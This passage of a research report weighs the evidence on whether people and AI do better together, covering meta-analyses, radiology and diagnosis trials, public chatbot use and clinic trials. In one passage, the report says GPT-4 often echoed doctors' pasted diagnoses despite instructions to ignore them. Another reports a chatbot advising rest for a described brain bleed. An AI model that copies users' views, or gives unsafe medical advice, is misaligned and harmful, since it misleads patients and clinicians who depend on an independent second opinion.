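$$\text{joint}-\text{AI}=xk-y(1-s),\qquad \text{joint}-\text{person}=ys-x(1-k).$$

The first equation is the rule that applied to the pottery inspector: the machine errors a person repairs, minus the machine successes they undo.

The values of $x$ and $y$ depend on how often the person and the AI fail on the same cases, and the figures below assume that their errors are independent. The figures also assume that $k$ and $s$ are equal, because one joint score isn't enough to calculate both. Each is then the share of disagreements that the person settles correctly, and the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone only if that share exceeds $\max(x, y)/(x + y)$.

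| | Hotel reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right ($x$) | 0.55 × 0.27 ≈ 15% | 0.81 × 0.27 ≈ 22% |
| Only the AI is right ($y$) | 0.45 × 0.73 ≈ 33% | 0.19 × 0.73 ≈ 14% |
| Disagreements people had to settle correctly to beat both | 69% | 61% |
| Disagreements they did settle correctly | 60% | 86% |

On reviews, the joint score therefore fell short of the AI's by 4 points, since $0.15\times0.60-0.33\times0.40\approx-0.04$. On birds it exceeded the person's by 9, since $0.14\times0.86-0.22\times0.14\approx0.09$. (With ten kinds of bird, the person and the AI can both be wrong in different ways, so the model is only approximate there.)

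Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. Thomas Malone, a co-author, repeats this explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. The last row of the table fits it, but ordinary stubbornness could produce much the same pattern. Someone who keeps 90% of their right answers and accepts only half of the good advice, whatever the task, would score 70% on reviews, which is below the AI alone, and 86% on birds, which is above both the AI and the person alone. Ignoring good advice lowers the score much more when the AI is the better of the two.

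The satellite images are a useful check because people were also better than the AI on that task, yet gained nothing measurable. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right and the person wrong in only about 7% of cases, which left little to gain. People would then have had to settle 77% of disagreements correctly just to match their accuracy alone. A gain of 2 or 3 percentage points would be hard to detect with 25 people per group.

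The person's errors and the AI's are probably not independent, since woodpeckers that look alike are hard for people too. If both tend to err on the same cases, $x$ and $y$ shrink by the same amount. Combining their judgments then helps less, and the person has to settle a larger share of the disagreements correctly.

On one pair of bird species, the woodpeckers, people who saw only the AI's answer did worse than people with no AI, and the warnings undid this harm. On reviews, the warnings made no difference to the cases that carried them. They helped mainly by leading people to follow the AI more on the other reviews, perhaps because its errors now seemed confined to a few types. Participants could easily have done better by reversing the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared. A review is either genuine or fake, so if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of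 the time. A participant who did this and followed the AI on the other reviews would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of them. Cabrera and colleagues think that participants didn't know what to do with the warnings.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported how well people, AI and the two together did at the same task. They found 106 experiments in 74 papers, with 370 effects to compare. To put the effects on one scale, they used Hedges' $g$, which divides each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a $g$ of −0.23 is a loss of about 2 points.

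| Comparison | Effects | Average $g$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy in decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy in creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Synergy where the person was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Synergy where the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

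The AI was better than people in about two-thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains the negative average. Weighting the last two rows by their numbers of effects gives −0.21, close to the reported figure. If people had been better in two-thirds of the comparisons, the same calculation would give about +0.13, so the overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The results also vary far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular arrangement.

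Creation tasks, such as writing a text, had open-ended answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that these tasks suit a partnership because they mix inspiration with routine filling-in that a machine can do. But the pair beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, so the AI was probably worse than people at most of these tasks. The advantage of creation tasks may also be partly another case of people doing well with an AI that is worse than they are, and it may shrink as AI gets better at writing.

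Much of the research had tried to improve advice by adding an explanation or a confidence level, but neither made a significant difference on average. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave some input and the person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work in advance:

- Physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% without their corrections and 75% for the therapists alone.
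- An AI sorted images into categories but passed an image to a person whenever it estimated that the person was more likely to be right. Together they reached 84%, compared with 75% for the AI and 67% for people.
- An AI drafted summaries and people edited them. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 that people scored when they wrote their own.

The three experiments that divided the work between people and AI had an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87. That can't establish that dividing the work is better than having the AI give advice. Nearly all the evidence up to 2023 came from experiments in which the AI gave advice.

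### Explanations and feedback

Most participants in these experiments also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers to see what opportunities to learn each experiment had offered. Typically, people worked through 30 cases in one session, without practice or being told the right answers. Only 10 of the papers included outcome feedback.

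| Experiments | Effects | Average synergy | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| With explanations, without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

This may explain why explanations made no difference on average. A person who reads the AI's reasons and then sees the right answer can learn which reasons go with mistakes. Without the right answer, an explanation may only make the advice more persuasive. In the model's terms, feedback could raise both $k$ and $s$.

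The evidence is suggestive at best. The interval around 0.30 includes zero, and so does the one around 0.12. The difference that feedback made among experiments with explanations was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. None of the 74 papers had varied feedback within an experiment, so those that offered it may have had more suitable tasks or more patient participants. Berger and colleagues adjusted for 12 other characteristics one at a time, and the direction of the effect held each time, but that can't rule out a characteristic nobody recorded. (The two analyses also disagree about how many effects involved explanations: 142 in the original and 172 in the re-analysis.)

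In three of the experiments, Berger and colleagues could track participants from case to case. Participants came to agree more with an AI that outperformed them, but only if they had informative signals to learn from. The experiments with rare targets showed that feedback does not solve every problem.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can reveal faulty judgement only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information available. Of the 46 recent studies of AI advice they examined, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to do this in at least one condition.

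One of their examples is an imaginary experiment on booking flights. Participants see an AI's prediction of whether each flight will be late, and lose 50 cents whenever they book a late flight or turn down a punctual one. They know that the AI is right 80% of the time, but not how common delays are. Suppose it is right about 80% of the late flights and 80% of the punctual ones. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay means an 80% chance of one, and nobody should book. If only one flight in ten is late, the chance is

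$$\frac{0.1\times0.8}{0.1\times0.8+0.9\times0.2}\approx 31\%,$$

and participants should book against the AI's prediction. An experimenter who counts how often people wrongly follow the AI can't separate poor judgement from a reasonable guess about delays.

The experiment with reviews and birds has a similar weakness. Anyone who believed that the AI was 90% accurate had good reason to follow it in almost every case. On birds, that person would have scored 73% and looked badly over-reliant, although the instructions were at fault. Hullman and colleagues' objection does not change the joint scores, since the pairs did perform as reported. But it makes those scores weaker evidence about human ability, because the task itself causes people to fail when the experimenter withholds information they need.

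### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

Testing AI advice on radiologists is more demanding than testing it on online workers, because radiologists are experts and often know things about the patient that the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients from Stanford University's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the experimenters varied whether they also saw an AI's probabilities for various abnormalities, the clinical history (the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), both or neither. Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the experimenters used the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer.

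The AI, a research system from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It gave a patient with an abnormality a higher probability than a patient without one 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's probability with a radiologist's estimate did so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not. But seeing the AI's predictions made no significant difference to the radiologists' average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

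The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's predictions. This helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when the AI gave an intermediate probability. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong, and overall the gains and losses cancelled out.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. That error alone could not have made their decisions worse, because they would still have moved in the right direction, but not far enough. They also treated the prediction as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray as their own opinion.

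Suppose half the patients with certain symptoms have pneumonia, and a faint shadow leads both the radiologist and the AI to put the chance at 60%. If the AI has responded only to that shadow, its prediction adds no information and the right estimate is still 60%. A radiologist who counts the AI's prediction as separate evidence multiplies the odds, $1.5\times1.5=2.25$, and arrives at 69%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study this error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. In their theory, whether advice helps or harms depends on how capable the AI is and how much its knowledge overlaps with the person's.

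Agarwal and colleagues then calculated how a hospital should use the AI's prediction to decide who reads each case. When they counted both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time, the best policy assigned most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and rarely showed a radiologist the prediction. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have shown them the prediction much more often. The advice therefore failed because of how radiologists used it, and training might change that.

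This was a calculation from the experiment, not a trial of the policy. It assumes that radiologists would read the delegated cases as they did in the experiment. The luggage experiments suggest that radiologists might well read differently if they knew the AI had already removed the easy cases.

### Answering before seeing the advice

One possible remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In the radiology experiment, 35 participants did this, reading 50 cases without the AI and then the same cases with it. Agarwal and colleagues used this design mainly so that nobody could remember a prediction from an earlier session.

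Having radiologists answer before seeing the AI's advice doesn't seem to have solved the problem. The evidence is indirect, because the harm to confident radiologists appears in an analysis that combines the 35 who answered first with 33 others, who read each case several times, at least two weeks apart, in varying order. Even an improvement would have been hard to interpret, because those who answer first also get a second look at the X-ray.

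The two-option model suggests that answering first will have mixed results. People tend to defend an answer they have already given, which should raise $k$ and lower $s$. Suppose that answering first raises $k$ by 10 percentage points and lowers $s$ by 10. On hotel reviews, the joint score would change by $1.5-3.3=-1.8$ points, because the extra advice people reject would more often be good than bad. On birds, it would change by $2.2-1.4=+0.8$ points. Answering first should therefore help on tasks that people do better than the AI.

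Whatever it does to the score, answering first also gives researchers the earlier answer they need to judge reliance.

### Handing over whole cases

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested delegation directly in an experiment where online participants classified statements as true or false. Participants could search the web and learned the right answer after each statement. In the first stage, they always saw the AI's probability $p$ that the statement was true. The experimenters had calibrated these probabilities, so about 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true.

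An AI that decides alone is right with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. Write $V(p)$ for the accuracy of a person who sees the probability $p$. If each case goes to whoever is more likely to be right, the accuracy at that probability is

$$W(p)=\max\{V(p),\,p,\,1-p\}.$$

Suppose the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, and people who see this figure classify such statements correctly 90% of the time. The AI should then decide alone. If the AI instead gives a 55% chance, it would do little better than a coin toss on its own, and a person with a search engine might be right 70% of the time.

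People who could see the AI's probability generally improved on its accuracy when it was uncertain, but were less accurate than the AI when it was confident. They must therefore sometimes have overruled it wrongly. In the second stage, each participant classified 40 statements, 8 under each of five arrangements.

| Who decides | What people see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | Most accurate |
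| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | No probability for the individual case | No detectable difference from the most accurate |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | Best without automation |
| People decide everything | One of three signals, like a traffic light | No detectable difference from seeing the probability |
| People decide everything | Nothing from the AI | Significantly worse than with the probability |

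This experiment kept the people and the AI the same and changed only how they worked together, so it is unusually direct evidence that task design affects the joint result. Most of the benefit came from assigning each case to either the AI or a person. Once the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high, showing people its advice on the rest added almost nothing. If people have to make every decision, for legal or other reasons, the advice is well worth giving, and crude advice works about as well as precise advice.

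Even with calibrated probabilities and feedback on the right answer every time, which should satisfy both Hullman's requirement and Berger's, participants still overruled a confident AI too often. Thirty or forty statements may be too few to learn from. But Agarwal and colleagues explain that participants gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight and trusted what they had found out on their own too much, which suggests that feedback would have to teach people about themselves as well as about the AI. The radiologists, in contrast, gave too little weight to the AI, so a single training course would probably not suit both groups.

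The participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, though this had little effect on their accuracy.

### What stronger models change

The fact-checking experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, and the best division of work clearly beat leaving everything to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues later estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best policy would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They didn't rerun the experiment, but combined the new model's probabilities with the old measurements of how people respond to a given probability. People might respond differently to a model they know is better.

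Arithmetic alone makes a result of this kind likely, because a human-AI pair can't beat the AI by more than the AI's error rate. Suppose that an AI identifies birds with 97% accuracy and people with 81%. If their errors are independent, only the person is right in 2.4% of cases and only the AI in 18%, so people would have to settle 88% of disagreements correctly just to match the AI. In the original experiment, with a much weaker AI, they settled about 86% correctly and improved the result. With the more accurate AI, the same skill would have made the result slightly worse.

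Recent experiments with language models mostly fit this pattern. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a fact-checking system that broke each claim into steps and let people inspect the intermediate results and supporting documents. Its 233 participants scored 66% on average, while the AI alone scored 70%. The 2026 meta-analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues also found augmentation without synergy, meaning that people using AI did better on average than people working alone, but not better than whichever of the two was stronger alone. Advice can still help the person a great deal, and more so as the AI improves, but the person then has less to add.

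People can still contribute when they know something that the AI doesn't. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate house prices with help from an AI that had only a table of data about each house. The people also saw a photograph of the house, and the person and the AI together did better than either alone. A second experiment, on classifying images, produced the same result when the person and the AI had different abilities. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history probably played the same role as the house photographs.

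But this advantage may last only until someone gives the AI the same information. Current models can read photographs and doctors' notes, so a designer who wants to rely on what people know has to ask whether the AI could be given it too. Some of it can't be, because nobody has recorded it, such as what a doctor may notice about how a patient walks into the room. Medical trials in which doctors discuss a whole case with a language model test a richer exchange than a single answer on a screen.

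Measuring accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people in a system may be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, provided they prevent rare errors with very serious consequences. Few of these experiments could test that, because a one-in-a-thousand error will hardly ever occur when each person sees 30 cases.

When an AI agent completes a long piece of work, the choice is often whether to release the result or send it to an expert. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as the statistical problem of automating as much as possible while meeting the experts' own standard of quality. Experts first judge a sample of the AI's answers, and their judgements determine which later answers the system can release without them. The experts then contribute mainly by setting the rule for release, and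 the number of answers they need to judge depends on how good the AI is.

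## Diagnosis with a chatbot

In the experiments on AI advice, the software already had the hotel review or the X-ray, but a chatbot has only what its user types. The user therefore decides both what to tell the chatbot about a case and what to do with its answer, and information can get lost on the way to the chatbot and on the way back.

### Fifty doctors and GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal references, such as Google or the medical reference site UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through a ChatGPT account. Nobody trained them to use it, and 14 of the 50 doctors had used such a chatbot at most once.

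For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, then chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. The graders didn't know who had written which answers. The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

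The confidence interval rules out a gain of more than 8 points, but not a modest one. The marking scheme gave 12 of its 19 marks for the findings for and against each diagnosis and only 2 for the final diagnosis, which favours a machine that can list evidence without getting tired. On the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right compared with doctors without it. The interval for that ratio is 0.9 to 4.0, so GPT-4 may have made no difference to the diagnosis or helped a great deal.

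### What "alone" meant

GPT-4 relied on a lot of human work even when it was tested "alone". The cases came from real patients, and clinicians had already taken the histories, examined the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the results. Goh and colleagues chose six of 105 available cases, excluding very rare and overly simple ones. They also replaced terms that would have revealed the diagnosis, describing "livedo reticularis", for example, as a purple, red, lacy rash.

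The researchers also wrote the prompt and refined it over several attempts. For each of the six cases, a doctor on the team entered the prompt, the case and the questions three times. The 92% therefore comes from 18 answers, and the 16-point lead over doctors without GPT-4 has a wide confidence interval (2 to 30 points).

In this report's terms, the 92% is the score of a joint system in which the people had finished their part before the test began. The comparison is fair in one respect, because the doctors worked from the same text. It is good evidence that GPT-4 reasoned better than they did, or at least wrote better answers, once somebody had put together the file. It is little evidence of how GPT-4 would do with a patient who has come in feeling tired and whose case nobody has written up yet.

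The doctors gained little from a tool that could outscore them, perhaps because they wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

### Changing the order of work

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and marking scheme with 70 other doctors, but changed how they worked with GPT-4. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then listed every suggested diagnosis in a table, with the evidence for and against it and whether the doctor, the model or both had proposed it. The doctor could discuss any of this with the model before giving a final answer.

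One group of doctors saw the model's analysis before writing their own and averaged 85%. The other group answered first, averaging 75%, and rose to 82% after seeing the model's analysis. The model alone averaged 87%. The overall difference between the groups could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps ($p=0.026$).

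Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over the earlier trial to tailoring the model for collaboration. That may be right, but three other things changed:

- The organisers showed every doctor how to paste the whole case into the system, whereas the doctors in the earlier trial could tell GPT-4 as much or as little as they liked. Pasting alone would prevent most loss of information on the way in.
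- The doctors were more used to chatbots. About 8% had never used one, compared with 32% in the earlier trial by Everett and colleagues' count.
- No group worked without AI throughout. The 75% comes from the first answers of doctors who knew that GPT-4 was about to comment on them, and who may have made less effort as a result.

Both groups could also see the joint table, so the trial can't show whether the table helped.

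Having doctors answer first, which is meant to protect their independence, made the model less independent here because the doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case. The model had instructions to ignore these answers when forming its own view, but it didn't always do so. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor had gone first, and in 3% when the model had. A second opinion that copies the first adds little, and the doctor may mistake it for confirmation. The software could avoid this by sending the model only the case, and adding the doctor's answers after the model has replied.

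### Correct suggestions that doctors turned down

A larger trial measured how often doctors took good advice. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) recruited 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists, for a set of ten difficult cases. Doctors in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 (a much stronger model than GPT-4), and could then revise their answer.

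Doctors' three diagnoses included the correct one in 57.5% of answers with GPT-5's help and 37.2% in the group without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor corrected the mistake in only 85. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

In the two-answer model from the previous section, these doctors had a $k$ close to 100%, because they almost never gave up a right answer for wrong advice. But their $s$, the rate at which they switched to right advice, was only 48%. They lost accuracy by being stubborn, whereas the radiologists shown wrong suggested ratings lost it by being too trusting. Many of the doctors could have added one of the chatbot's diagnoses without dropping their own favourite, since an answer could contain three.

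This trial also shows why a doctor's first answer can be a poor baseline. Doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group that expected no help. The AI group had somewhat less experience, which may account for part of the gap, but they may also have saved their effort for the second attempt. GPT-5 improved their accuracy by 32 points compared with their own first answers, but by 20 points compared with the separate group.

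Training might make doctors more willing to accept good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors in Pakistan took a course on AI before the trial. Bentegeac and colleagues report scores of 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without, by far the largest gain in any of these trials. But all the doctors took the course, so nobody knows how much the model would have raised their scores without the training.

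| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37% | 58% | 77% |

The first row gives medians, the next two give averages, and the last gives the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis. The later trials found augmentation, but none found synergy.

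### What the pooled results can support

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review and meta-analysis in npj Digital Medicine, compared clinicians who used language models with clinicians who didn't. It included ten peer-reviewed studies from a search of four databases up to June 2025. They measured such different outcomes that each pooled figure rests on only two or three studies.

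| Outcome | Studies | Pooled effect of adding the model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of diagnosis or interpretation | 2 | 1.59 times as many correct | 0.08 to 32.74 times |
| Combined score for diagnosis and management | 2 | +4.88 percentage points | 0.65 to 9.12 |
| Time taken | 3 | +0.4 minutes | −4.18 to 4.97 |

The interval in the first row runs from a 92% fall in correct answers to a 33-fold rise, so the result is almost useless. The second row is statistically significant, but its prediction interval, the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall, runs from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. The average gain in those two studies was therefore probably real, but it gives a hospital almost no idea what to expect from its own chatbot. Clinicians also wrote better documents with a model's help, although about 26% to 36% of the documents contained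 factual errors, depending on the study.

The average also hides differences between tasks. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), Goh's group tested decisions about what to do for a patient rather than what the patient had. In that trial of 92 doctors, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes to each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. A list of considerations may help more when there are several good answers, but the scoring and the way the doctors used the model could also explain the difference from the diagnostic trial.

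### Members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the user, unlike a doctor, doesn't know which facts a diagnosis needs. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in Britain and gave each up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or the National Health Service website.

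When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The odds of success were 1.76 times as high in the group without a chatbot. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, about 47% of the other group did.

The models did less well at choosing the course of action, which they got right 56.3% of the time on their own. Participants got it right about 43% of the time, with or without a chatbot.

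Bean and colleagues also checked which conditions the models had mentioned during the conversations, which shows roughly where the right answers disappeared:

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer when given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

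Averaged over the three models, the rate fell by 26 points between the first row and the second, and by at least 34 points between the second and the third. The larger drop therefore came after the model had named a relevant condition. Participants kept at most half of the correct suggestions, which is close to the 48% for the doctors in the nephrology trial, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

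Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations to see how this happened. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Participants added symptoms later in 7 of those 16, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Other participants narrowed the conversation with leading questions such as "Could this be related to stress?" One participant deliberately withheld facts to check the model's suggestions against them.

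The models also caused some of the problems. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Two conversations went wrong because the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the scenario, which in one case was "Saudi Arabia". In another two, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as it received more details.

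Participants then had to choose which conditions to list in their final answers. The models had suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. This is unsurprising, because someone who doesn't know whether their headache is a migraine or a bleed has no good way to choose between the two. Two participants seem to have relied on how the model came across, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

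Part of the gap between the models and the participants may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be correct than a person who listed one. But this can't explain why chatbot users did worse than people with a search engine, since the researchers scored both groups the same way.

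Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did but well below the models given the full text. Some information seems to get lost even when both sides of the conversation are language models. The simulated patients' scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard, so a company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could easily miss the problem.

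The models date from 2024. Newer ones may give more consistent advice and ask better questions, which would help draw out the information that users leave out. The model would also have to give one clear recommendation, or explain how to tell its suggestions apart, so that users know which one to follow.

### Strengths that a written case leaves out

A doctor in a consulting room asks questions, examines the patient and notices what the patient hasn't mentioned. A patient who complains of tiredness may not think to mention weight loss, so the doctor asks about it. The doctor may also feel a lump in the abdomen that the patient didn't know about, or wonder why someone with a bad cough hasn't mentioned smoking.

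Written cases leave almost no room for these skills. The history and examination are already complete, and the case must include everything essential or it would have no answer. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these skills and didn't assess them. Doctors only have to reason from a tidy summary, which language models do very well. Such a trial can show that doctors reason less well than a model from the same summary, but it doesn't measure what they contribute by gathering and summarizing the information.

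More realistic comparisons seem to favour people more. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Bentegeac and colleagues, covered 4,609 studies. Language models outperformed people in only 33% of the direct comparisons, and less often when the task was more realistic or the clinicians were more experienced. Many of the models were weaker than today's, so the 33% is probably out of date, even if the pattern still holds.

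The experiment with the public indirectly shows the value of questioning patients. Doctors interview patients because patients don't know which symptoms matter, and an interview would have recovered much of what the participants left out. But questioning need not remain a human strength, since a chatbot can also ask about weight loss and doesn't have to hurry to see the next patient. Pressing on the abdomen is harder to hand over to a machine because it requires both a hand and the experience to recognize a lump by touch.

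### The doctor's judgment as a cost

If GPT-5 finds the right diagnosis 77% of the time and doctors who have seen its suggestion find it 58% of the time, leaving the decision to the doctors lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points. On this view, this loss will grow as models improve, unless doctors become much more willing to change their minds.

*DxDirector* reverses the usual roles of doctor and language model. Its model runs the whole diagnosis, and the doctor only does what the model can't, such as observing symptoms, examining the patient and carrying out laboratory tests. The doctor's judgment has no role. The paper rates a model partly by how few of these tasks it requests and what share of them are useful, which treats the doctor's work as something to minimize.

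Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 227 radiologists, has made a less drastic proposal. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, he suggested dividing cases by the AI's confidence, as in the fact-checking experiment, and showing clinicians its advice only when they are unsure. But a chatbot's confidence depends on what the user has told it, so it can be confidently wrong because the user forgot to mention a symptom.

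The argument from accuracy is strong for work that begins with a finished file, such as a second opinion on a patient's records, but weaker for a consultation. DxDirector's division of labour relies on the substitution assumption, in this case that doctors will examine patients just as well after they have stopped thinking about the diagnosis. A doctor who listens to a heart only because a machine prompted it may not report that the patient's ankles are swollen. Trials with real patients are needed to establish whether this happens often enough to outweigh the model's better reasoning.

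### Trials in working clinics

Michigan Public (2026) describes Njeri, a Kenyan clinical officer who sees patients independently, much like a nurse practitioner. She listened to an infant's chest and heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect, and a specialist later confirmed the diagnosis. Njeri says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits an AI tool that double-checks her work. The tool works from written notes, so it could not have detected the sound.

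*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this tool in 16 Kenyan clinics. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and are not doctors, to work with or without the tool. GPT-4o read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, so they did not have to decide what to put in a prompt. However, the model still had only the information they had written down.

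Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care and missed diagnoses. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably changed because the two groups' patients were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is clear evidence of an effect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit could easily have gone undetected.

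Other results looked better for the tool. Experts who read 2,000 of the records were more likely to judge the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate in the AI group. The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed the advice fully in only 20% and partly in 57%, and the experts thought the officers' response unjustified in 72%. Since most of the advice was sound, the experts were presumably objecting in most cases to officers who ignored some or all of it. On its face, this repeats the nephrology result and supports the view that human judgment gets in the way.

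But the experts saw only the records, and a study in Nigeria gives a reason to doubt such reviews. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics draft a plan for each patient, which they could revise after feedback from a language model. Academic doctors who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. Doctors at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients without knowing which plan was which, saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests also did not show that the feedback helped the workers detect significantly more disease. A language model can make a plan read better without making it more suitable for the patient, and only someone who has seen the patient is well placed to notice.

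The workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so resistance to the advice was not the main problem. Abaluck and colleagues found that the workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice when it agreed with the on-site doctor's decision, so their filtering added little. But if so many changes brought so little improvement, the advice itself can't have been much better than the workers' original plans, at least with the information they had typed in.

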